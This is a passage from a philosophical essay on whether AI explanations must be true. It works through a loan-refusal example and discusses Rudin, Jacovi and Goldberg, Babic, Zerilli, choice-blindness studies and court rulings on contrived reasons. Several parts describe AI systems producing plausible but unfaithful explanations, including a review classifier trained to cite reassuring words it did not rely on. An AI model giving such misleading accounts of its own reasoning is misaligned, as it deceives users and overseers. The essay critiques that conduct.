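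Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. But their dispute with Vredenburgh is about whether institutions owe people an explanation at all. Even a lender with no duty to explain would not help the applicant by sending a false one.

### Finding errors and discrimination

Suppose a clerk typed the wrong postcode, and the applicant lives outside the flagged area. The correct score is 10, so the lender should have granted the loan. An applicant whose letter cited the postcode would notice the mistake at once, while one whose letter cited credit history would have no reason to check the address.

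Mistakes of this kind are probably common in systems with many inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of these incorrectly and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin adds that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

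A false explanation can also lead people to find the wrong kind of discrimination. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not a simple weighted sum and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Since both correlate with race, a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores without making the same calculation. If Rudin is right, banning race as an input would leave the scores just as unequal, because they would still depend on age and criminal history.

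Investigators can sometimes do without explanations. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses the philosopher Krishnan's argument that people can largely identify discrimination by examining a system's outcomes and training data. In our case, a regulator could discover the flag without reading any letters, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. Buijsman accepts this but thinks explanations may still help, since no set of tests is sure to catch every problem. An investigator who relies on an explanation needs it to be true of the system.

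### Assigning responsibility

Someone at the lender decided to deduct nine points from applicants in certain postcodes. The applicant who believes the credit-history letter will never ask who made that decision, and may well blame the refusal on not having borrowed earlier.

Responsibility also matters to people who use a system to make decisions about others. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, imagines a doctor whose software reports skin cancer without giving a reason. If she doesn't understand how it works or when to rely on it, she can hardly decide for herself whether to accept the diagnosis, and the patient can't easily hold her responsible for accepting it. Cheon therefore makes the decision-maker's autonomy one of two grounds for explicability, alongside warranted trust on the part of the people affected. Robbins had argued that explanations should go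 only to the decision-maker, because an applicant who hears that their debts are too high for their income can't judge whether that is a good reason to refuse them. Cheon answers that applicants may also need background knowledge, but that this doesn't make the explanation unnecessary.

A false explanation would undermine the decision-maker's autonomy while appearing to support it. A loan officer who saw "credit history too short" on the screen might override the system for a customer who had borrowed abroad for decades, and feel in control. But the officer would be correcting a fault the system did not have and leaving in place the postcode flag that caused the refusal.

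### Deciding how far to trust

The experiments on empty and misleading explanations showed that it is fairly easy to increase people's trust. Cheon argues that the moral duty is to make trust warranted, and that nobody has a moral duty to increase it. People can trust what doesn't deserve it, and a firm may profit when they do. For trust to be warranted, the system and the people and institutions behind it have to be trustworthy.

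Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend shows why a false explanation is dangerous here. If the explanation were false and sounded absurd, the judge would probably ignore it and might distrust the prediction too. If it were true and sounded absurd, the judge would have good reason to be suspicious. But if it is false and sounds sensible, the judge stops looking for problems just when there may be one, and the defendant suffers the consequences. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg say that such an explanation may be worse than the other possibilities. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an invented medical example in which a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The explanation reassures the doctor, but the prediction is actually based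 on the weekday of the appointment or the time since the last visit. A doctor who knew this would surely reject the prediction.

True explanations do not automatically justify more trust either. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters the desirable kind of trust only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to monitor the system less. They doubt this happens when doctors use medical AI, because test results are better evidence of the AI's reliability than explanations are, and a doctor who reads an explanation to check an output is monitoring the AI rather than trusting it.

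They think explanations can do more for the patient, who has to trust the doctor and the AI together. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a skin lesion. The AI is more accurate on average, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's verdict lie well away from the lesion, so the dermatologist follows their own judgement. If explanations often help doctors catch errors like this, patients have a good reason to trust the pair, because the doctor does not trust the AI completely.

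The benefit depends on the highlights showing what the system actually relied on. The dermatologist might accept a bad verdict if the method highlighted the lesion only because doctors expect to see it highlighted, or reject a good one if the method highlighted random patches of skin.

One purpose that doesn't require an explanation to be true of the system is signalling how likely an answer is to be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented word-highlighting system produced meaningless highlights, but users still benefited from them as this kind of signal. A green or red light would have served users as well without giving them a false belief about how the system worked. Users also have no good reason to rely on the signal unless someone has checked that sensible-looking explanations go with correct answers.

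### Learning about a subject, and feeling respected

Some people want an explanation of the answer, not of the system that produced it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, or reached it by a method no person would use. An account of that would help the student much less than "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120", which is useful whether or not the model calculated it this way.

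They conclude that the need for faithfulness depends on the use. Medicine, law and finance require it, while education and storytelling benefit more from plausibility. This is a fair objection to the claim that every explanation from an AI system must be faithful. But the example doesn't show that plausibility is enough for the student, because the multiplication is true of arithmetic, and a convincing but incorrect method would leave the student worse off. The stakes are also a poor guide to which kind of truth someone needs. A patient with a serious illness may ask only what the illness is, and needs facts about medicine. A scientist who hopes to learn from the patterns a model has found needs facts about the model, even if nothing urgent depends on them.

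The credit-history letter is a decent lesson in how lenders often make decisions, but it misleads an applicant who takes it as a fact about this lender.

The letter is most successful at making the applicant feel respected, which the Dublin study of court rulings found very important to trust. This feeling depends on what the applicant believes. An applicant who thinks the lender considered their case and answered honestly will feel respected even if the answer was dishonest, so the feeling does not show that the lender respected them.

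| Purpose | Would the credit-history letter serve if believed? | Why? | Letters that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one's conduct | No | A longer history leaves the score at 1 | Income, postcode, formula |
| Contesting the decision | No | The applicant would dispute something the lender did not consider | Postcode, formula |
| Finding errors and discrimination | No | Nobody would think to check the postcode | Postcode, formula |
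| Assigning responsibility | No | The applicant would not ask who chose the flag | Postcode, formula |
| Deciding how far to trust | No, except by luck | Confidence would rise whether or not the lender deserved it | Postcode, formula |
| Learning about a subject | Sometimes | It may be true of lenders generally | Depends on the subject |
| Feeling respected | Yes, while the belief lasts | The feeling depends on what the applicant believes | Any that the applicant can understand |

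The formula letter serves only those who can read it, or who know someone who can.

### The argument from deception

An explanation meant to make a refused applicant feel respected, the purpose in the last row of the table, still needs to be true, even if a false one would achieve that. A lender that answers "Why did you refuse me?" with "Your credit history is too short" is asserting that this was its reason. If the real reason was different, the assertion is false, and if the lender knows that, the letter is a lie. If software wrote the letter and nobody checked it, the lender has still vouched for something it had no grounds to believe.

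An applicant's satisfaction with a lender's letter does not excuse a false explanation, because the applicant is satisfied only on the assumption that the letter is true. Few applicants would still be satisfied if the lender added, "This reason may have played no part in our decision." The view that a convincing explanation is enough, at least in its crude form, can therefore benefit a lender only while its customers expect explanations to be true.

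Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) come close to this argument in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They say that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. One reason people explain a decision is to persuade others that it was right, but the person who asks usually wants to understand how it came about. When the decision is wrong, an explanation designed to persuade can turn what looks like an innocent mistake into something more like a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

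Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a system that classifies film reviews in two steps. One component selects a few words, and another uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive or negative. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selecting component responds to the word "Iran", which in this invented case appears mostly in negative reviews. But its developers trained it to select words that people would give as reasons, so it passes on "disappointed", and the system classifies the review as negative. A user would think that the system had misread one word. Jacovi and Goldberg say the model has an incentive to lie, but it doesn't need a motive to behave this way. The developers chose to reward it for selecting plausible words, and they could have done so without meaning to deceive anyone.

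The argument doesn't oblige the lender to explain anything, since a lender that stays silent tells no lie. It also allows approximations, provided people present them as such. Rudin proposes that researchers stop calling a simplified copy of a model an explanation and instead use terms such as "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would prefer not to need such copies. If a simple copy agrees with a complicated model 90% of the time, then on Rudin's account a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a lender that based its letters on them would not know which letters were wrong. Rudin concludes that nobody could trust the explanations or the model being explained. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because the copy might reach the same outputs from different inputs, as ProPublica's model may have done. For decisions that deeply affect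 people's lives, Rudin wants institutions to use models that people can follow directly.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan applications and criminal records. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by understanding its results, then finding and correcting problems in the data. But a company that charges for each prediction has little incentive to publish rules that anyone could apply for free. Rudin therefore proposes that no one use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without first proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable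 Machine Learning* (2021) says that under this rule, institutions would probably use opaque models for such decisions rarely, if ever.

The evidence about accuracy is good in lending and criminal justice. It is much weaker for systems that work with images, where Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define, and it has little bearing on language models. The claim that explanations of opaque models cannot be trusted is also too strong. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or even a particular kind of input. Buijsman points out that counterfactual explanations, such as the income letter, can be correct even about a model that nobody understands.

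Vredenburgh would let an institution make decisions with a complicated model and explain them with simpler rules, provided that someone tests the rules against the model on new cases. Rudin rejects this position. The arrangement would keep the benefits of complexity, but testing for agreement cannot detect the problem with the distance letter, which matches every current decision while naming the wrong input. An applicant who used the letter to contest a refusal would complain about branch locations. The simpler rules would serve Vredenburgh's own purposes only if they both predicted the system's decisions and named factors it actually uses.

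### Accuracy instead of explanation

Perhaps people need accurate systems more than they need explanations. The philosopher London made the best-known argument for this view in 2019, in the context of medicine, and Buijsman discusses it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also harmed patients with treatments backed by a convincing theory. London thinks that success in clinical trials is the best reason to use a treatment, and that people should choose medical algorithms on the same basis.

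Buijsman replies that London should compare the algorithm with the doctor's reasoning, not with a drug. A doctor may be unable to say how lithium works but can say why they prescribed it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. An algorithm that makes a diagnosis does part of the doctor's reasoning, and we often ask for the reasons behind a diagnosis. A doctor also can't infer much from good average results about an unusual patient, for whom the algorithm may be far less reliable. Software can flag unusual cases but can't identify which of them the algorithm has handled sensibly. Buijsman admits that explanations have not yet been shown to help people spot the mistakes.

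Cheon concedes more to London. If trials show that a pill is safe and effective, and people know when to take it, nobody needs to explain its mechanism. Explicability is a prima facie duty, which a weightier duty can override, so a hospital may be right to choose a more accurate system over one it can explain. But people expect decisions about loans and parole to be fair as well as accurate, and accuracy doesn't show that they are fair. Even if our lender's formula predicted defaults extremely well, the neighbour across the boundary would still get a loan that the applicant did not.

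London's argument supports doing without some explanations, but it doesn't support accepting false ones. A hospital could tell a patient, "This system was right in 94 of 100 test cases, and we don't know why it flagged your scan." That would be honest, and the patient could decide what to do. London's examples also count against the view that an explanation need only be convincing, since the harmful treatments he describes came with convincing explanations.

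### True explanations that mislead

The income letter is a harder problem for the truth reading, because the lender can use it to keep the applicant from finding out about the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review system raises a similar problem. Its second component received only the word "disappointed", so the highlight was faithful by the usual standard. It misled people because they assumed that the system chose its answer after selecting the word.

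Some experiments suggest that this can happen. Jacovi and Goldberg took real systems of this two-step kind and trained another program to guess their verdicts from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system, it guessed correctly on 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%. So the highlights carried information in a form that no reader would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the systems may not have used this information, but nothing guaranteed that they didn't. They propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation must be faithful and must also work the way people will naturally take it to work.

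By that standard, the income letter fails if the applicant will naturally read it as giving the main reason for the refusal. Truth is therefore not sufficient, but the lender still should not send something false. The lender can correct the income letter by adding that the postcode took off nine points, but it would have to withdraw the credit-history letter because that letter is false.

Anyone who wants to change their conduct, contest a decision, find errors, assign responsibility or judge how far to trust a system needs an explanation that is true of the system and includes the facts relevant to that purpose. A student can learn about a subject from an explanation that is true of the subject but not of the system. A false explanation reliably serves only an applicant's wish to feel respected, and only while the applicant believes it.

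## Is a justification owed instead, and do human decision-makers give true reasons?

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know what led the lender to refuse, or may want the lender to defend the refusal. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone based a decision on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision whether or not anyone acted on them.

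In our case, a normative reason for refusing the loan can differ from the reason that led to the refusal. Suppose that 3% of the lender's past borrowers with the applicant's income and a clean record defaulted, compared with 9% of those who had missed one payment, and that the lender loses money on any group in which more than 8% default. The missed payment is then a good normative reason for refusing. But it did not decide the case, because on its own it would not have led to a refusal, whereas the postcode flag would have.

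The lender could now write a fifth letter, the missed-payment letter: "You missed a payment, and borrowers like you who miss payments default too often." Both statements are true, and together they make a respectable case for refusing. If the lender owes the applicant only a justification, this letter might be enough.

### The case for justification

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They start from the failings of post hoc methods. LIME's weighted sum, for example, matches a model only around one applicant, as a straight line matches a curve only near the point where they touch. The next applicant therefore gets different weights, and neither set describes how the model works. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. It is presented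 as a motivating reason but isn't one. It isn't a good normative reason either, because an automated fitting procedure does not reliably track what matters morally.

Babic and colleagues also think that explanations answer the wrong question. In their example, an automated system has placed a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. To justify this, the hospital would have to compare how badly Tom and the others need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health each patient would gain. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. People have to do this reasoning themselves, and Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should hand it over to a machine.

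Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with an appeals court. The appeal judge takes the trial judge's written reasons as given and asks whether they are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police, but she does not try to find out why he really decided as he did. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

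This view differs from the plausibility reading because an argument can convince everyone and still be bad. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would have been wrong even if a whole population had approved of it. They are also right that a true explanation may justify nothing. In one of their examples, a simple, transparent algorithm allocates organs by sensible criteria but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. An applicant who understands every term in the formula letter may likewise think the refusal indefensible.

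### Can a justification replace a true account?

The neighbour just outside the flagged area belongs to the same 9% group as the applicant but got the loan. If the lender thought that one missed payment made such borrowers too risky, it would have refused them both. The missed-payment letter therefore justifies a policy that the lender does not follow, and the applicant cannot tell this from the letter.

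The red sports car raises the same difficulty. A committee that saw only the algorithm's sensible criteria would approve the algorithm, and would change its mind only on learning about the car. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They say that whether the policy is still defensible depends on why this happens. White patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure may be missing illness in Black patients. To find out which, someone has to learn true facts about how the measure behaves, so the justification depends on the kind of information it was meant to make unnecessary.

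Babic and colleagues allow one exception to the comparison with appeals. A bribe to the trial judge would be relevant, however good the written reasons were. They treat this as an extreme case, but it is hard to see why a bribe would matter if only the quality of the reasons did. The bribe matters partly because it shows that the written reasons did not decide the case. A lender whose flag was a proxy for race would be in much the same position.

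They also accept that people can make up false justifications, and that a justification is worse if it misleads. They argue, among other things, that requiring justifications checks power, because the decision-maker has to give a reason that others can challenge. The check is weak if the lender can look through its files after the refusal and pick whichever reason would survive a challenge.

A justification is enough when the only question is whether an outcome is right. If a surgeon asks whether this patient should get this kidney today, the medical and moral reasons for it hold whatever the software relied on. The loan applicant could ask a similar question, and the default rates would help answer it. But someone who asks how the lender treated them needs the motivating reason too. A lender could honestly give both: "Our system refused you because of your postcode. We have reviewed the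 refusal and think it was right, because of your missed payment." The applicant could then ask about the neighbour.

### Does a model have reasons?

The reasons discussed so far have been the lender's. If a model could have reasons of its own, a good explanation might simply state them.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can usefully treat models this way. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, people can guess a chess program's next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its code. Zerilli would say that the model that told wolves from huskies by the background "believed" snow indicated a wolf. This description is warranted if it makes the model's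 behaviour easier to predict, whether or not the model has a mind. It also gives us grounds to reject the model's answer, because snow is not a feature of wolves.

Zerilli thinks explanations of this sort are often sufficient for judging whether a decision was justified, even if they do not match the model's internal calculations. A town council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members taken during the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded most members.

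Zerilli requires that the factors cited were "in fact operative". His test is whether someone who knew them could predict the model's outputs significantly better than chance. The credit-history letter fails this test, but the distance letter passes, and here Zerilli is somewhat lenient. For a model that depends on race only through age and criminal history, as Rudin suspects COMPAS does, he calls an explanation that cites race misleading in some measure, but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. An investigator who wanted to know which input to remove would probably disagree.

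Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, also want explanations that give reasons, but they start from responsibility. Often a person, such as a loan officer, must be directly responsible for a decision made with the help of AI. Like Cheon's doctor, she needs to know what a recommendation is based on, and they think reasons serve her especially well. For example, if she would grant a loan that the system recommends refusing, she needs to know what counted against the applicant so that she can weigh it against her own reasons.

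In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both proposals. On some theories, a motivating reason is a state of the agent that leads to the action and involves taking something to count in favour of it. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to taking something to count in favour of an action. On other theories, giving someone's reason means showing the decision in a positive light from that person's point of view. Whoever gives the reason must be able to answer further questions about what the person cares about and why. Graff argues that neither opaque models nor the methods for explaining them meet this condition.

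The lender's formula illustrates Graff's point. If the applicant asks why a postcode should count against anyone, the answer isn't in the formula and has to come from the people who put the flag there. If a network had learned the pattern from past loans, there might be no such people, and the lender would have to decide whether it was willing to defend the pattern. Graff recommends treating the output of explanation methods as causal explanations, and warns that talking about a model's reasons may lead users to expect too much of the model and rely on it too heavily.

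Both sides could accept that snow influenced the wolf classifier, so much of the dispute is about how to describe that influence. Zerilli's vocabulary is convenient for predicting what a model will do, but Graff's is safer in a letter to an applicant, because "The system believed you were a risk" suggests that somebody weighed the applicant's case when nobody did.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) largely avoids the question by distinguishing two kinds of explanation that an AI system can give for its statements. A process explanation describes how the system arrived at a statement, for example by finding it on Wikipedia. A rationalising explanation shows why the statement is rational to believe, by giving evidence, an argument or a proof. If the lender's system states that our applicant is likely to default, the 9% default rate is a rationalising explanation and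 the calculation that led to a score of 1 is a process explanation.

Evans and colleagues hold that good explanations of either kind consist of true statements. But a rationalising explanation is true if the evidence it cites is sound, even if the system never used that evidence. The recipient therefore needs to know which kind of explanation it is. The missed-payment letter is harmful mainly because it gives a rationalising explanation to someone who asked about the process.

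### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins thinks a principle of explicability for AI is misdirected because the need for an explanation depends on the act, not on who or what performs it. He asks his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing, and it would be odd to require all children to be explicable. Similarly, a system that blocks a credit card until the customer confirms a payment doesn't need to explain itself, but a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a person or a machine made the decision.

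Babic and colleagues see their own view as a way of carrying out this proposal, but Robbins asks for more. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced, when it happens to be the best move. The move is justified, but nobody should take his advice about the next one. He also imagines an algorithm that correctly labels someone a dangerous criminal because of the person's race. The label is right, but the explanation doesn't justify it. Robbins therefore wants to be told the considerations that actually contributed to a decision, so that a person can accept or overrule it. The missed-payment letter fails this standard because it leaves out the postcode.

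Robbins adds that an explanation is useful for this purpose only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable. For example, a reviewer can tell that being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood are bad reasons for refusing someone a loan, and that a low ratio of debt to savings is a good reason for granting one. But then, Robbins argues, the lender could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. He concludes that institutions should not use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation.

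The dilemma is less severe than it looks. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only applicants' grades and test scores without knowing which combination identifies the best students. Our lender could likewise know that income and missed payments are acceptable inputs but need data to learn that it should multiply one by 4 and the other by 6.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) keeps Robbins's focus on decisions but draws a less restrictive conclusion. Buijsman points out that people sometimes agree on all the facts of a case and dispute only the reasoning, which requires knowing what led to the decision. Since nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems, Buijsman proposes that institutions use them only where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system, and avoid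 systems whose output is close to the decision itself. For example, a lender could let a network read incomes from scanned bank statements and have an officer apply the lending rules, but it should not use a network that outputs "refuse".

The arrangement works only if the person really makes the decision. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time on the task. Buijsman uses this result to show that a more accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions. It also matters for explanations, because a recruiter who follows a recommendation and afterwards writes down some reasons for it may believe them even though none of them played any part in the decision.

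### Do people know their own reasons?

There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. The best-known collection of it is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

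In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Memorising "ocean–moon" made them about twice as likely to name Tide. They explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position explain their behaviour by applying a general theory about what usually causes it, rather than by observing its actual causes. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. An honest loan officer asked to explain a refusal might write the credit-history letter in this way.

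In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people gave reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three trials per participant, they used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter when later reports of suspicion were included. In the other trials, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

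The effect extends beyond trivial preferences to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

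These experiments show that people can give false reasons sincerely and fluently, but not how often they do. The researchers set up situations in which the true cause was hidden or the choice had been swapped, and a shopper choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to report. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that the shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one they examined. If so, position affected the choice only through judgements of quality, and the shoppers were not entirely wrong to cite quality. A loan officer who works through a written checklist is much better placed to know what decided a case than someone asked why they chose a face.

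### A double standard?

If people are often wrong about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand true reasons from machines. London made this objection in passing when he argued for accuracy over explanation, and Zerilli and colleagues (2019) develop it in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decision-making is also quite opaque, and worry that regulators hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. When we ask officials to justify a decision, we expect to hear about their beliefs and aims, not their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should expect the same type of explanation from algorithms and not insist on the details of a system's architecture.

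In his later article, Zerilli adds that a machine doing a human's job should by default meet the norms for that job, and that its explanations should predict its behaviour at least as well as officials' explanations predict theirs. The second standard is hard to apply because, as Zerilli admits, it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect what motivated them.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes right, and self-driving cars are one of their concerns. Cars might be a special case because, after a crash, "The car believed the road was clear" would not help an engineer prevent the next one. Zerilli accepts that people may need a deeper explanation to repair a system that has malfunctioned, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

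In lending, there are other reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people. One formula may decide a hundred thousand applications, and any fault in it affects all of them. It is also much easier to find the true reasons for a formula's decision. An inspector can resubmit our application without the flag and see the score rise to 10, but nobody can make a loan officer forget the postcode and decide the case again. If true reasons are that much easier to get from machines, the higher standard doesn't have to be unfair.

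*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* gives a further answer to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give a reason for what they have done, they tend to act in line with it afterwards. A loan officer who tells an applicant "We don't lend to anyone who has missed a payment" will find it awkward to lend to the next applicant who has missed one. The reason may have been false when the officer gave it, but it becomes a better guide to the officer's later decisions. An explanation that a separate method attaches to a model's output does not change how the model decides later cases.

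Choice-blindness research lends this some support. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey. People who accepted the reversed answers tended to shift their views towards them, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people the researchers had also asked to argue for the answers. Giving a reason does seem to commit people to it, though here it committed them to views they had not held. This commitment also does little to help an applicant who has already received a false reason.

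### When institutions must give their real reasons

Psychology can show how well people report their reasons, but not what others are entitled to expect of those people. Human institutions are a better guide to that, and some reject a good reason for a decision if it was not the real one.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Commission had refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission said it was applying principles the courts had already laid down, but the Supreme Court found that the courts had laid down no such principles. The Commission then argued that its own experience of reorganisations supported the order, but the Court would not uphold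 the order on a ground the Commission hadn't relied on when making it. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time on the basis of its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order.

If the court had cared only whether the outcome was justifiable, it could have settled the case four years earlier. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with a better argument they thought of later. The rule does not apply to our lender, which is a private firm. If it did, the lender could not send the credit-history letter and then defend the refusal in court by citing the 9% default rate.

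But the rule does not establish that an agency's stated grounds were its real ones. Courts usually accept the stated grounds and avoid inquiring into officials' minds, much as Babic and colleagues say of appeal judges. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was an exception. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

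The Supreme Court held that Ross was allowed to add such a question and that the evidence before him could reasonably support doing so. But it sent the decision back, by five to four, because the reason he gave seemed contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", meaning the requirement that agencies explain themselves. The 2020 census did not include the question.

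The ruling has limits. The Court said an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and judges should look behind a stated reason only in unusual circumstances. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The Court judged the sincerity of an institution and its head without examining what had happened in anyone's brain.

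Courts also test the reasons that prosecutors give in jury selection. US prosecutors can reject a limited number of potential jurors for almost any reason, but not because of race. If the defence suspects race, the prosecutor has to give another reason, and the judge has to decide whether it is genuine. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors rejected all four of the Black jurors who remained in the pool and gave a long list of reasons other than race. Their notes, which came to light many years later, had the names of the Black candidates highlighted in green. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, although at least some of the stated reasons would have been acceptable if they had been genuine.

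Institutions don't always ask for reasons. American juries usually convict or acquit without giving any, and most people accept this. So the comparison with human decision-makers doesn't support a general duty to explain. It also doesn't support demanding every step of a system's internal process, since no court asks that of an official. Zerilli and colleagues are right that this counts against the strictest versions of the view that an explanation must be true of the system.

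The comparison supports the plausibility reading much less. People who hear about the face experiments conclude that the participants were mistaken, even though their explanations were sincere and sounded sensible. Where the law does require a reason, as in the census and jury cases, a convincing and even adequate one can fail because it wasn't the reason for the decision. By that standard, the lender would have to mention the postcode, even if it could defend the refusal on other grounds. The lender would also be easier to hold to the standard than Ross was, because an inspector can find the nine points in one line of its formula, while the challengers in the census case worked from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents.

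## If an explanation must be true, what must it be true of?

An inspector can find the nine points for the postcode in the lender's formula. But the lender could use a respected method to calculate the postcode's contribution to the refusal and truthfully report that it was zero. By the same method, it could also report nine points, or two thirds of the decision. Each figure is correct for a slightly different question about the same simple formula, so a demand for "the true explanation" is incomplete unless it specifies the question.

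### Three ways to get the loan

The income letter and the postcode letter each name a single change that would bring the applicant's score to 10. Removing the missed payment would bring it only to 7, but removing it and having an income of 47,500 would be a third way to get the loan. None of these three changes is larger than necessary. If we also count larger changes, the number of possibilities is unlimited. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that one can always offer arbitrarily many counterfactuals for the same output.

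A lender that uses a network needs a way to pick one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the best-known method in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. It searches for an altered application, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the two applications. A large λ forces the search to reach the wanted output, and the distance term keeps the changes small. The method only has to run the model, so a lender can use it without revealing how the model works.

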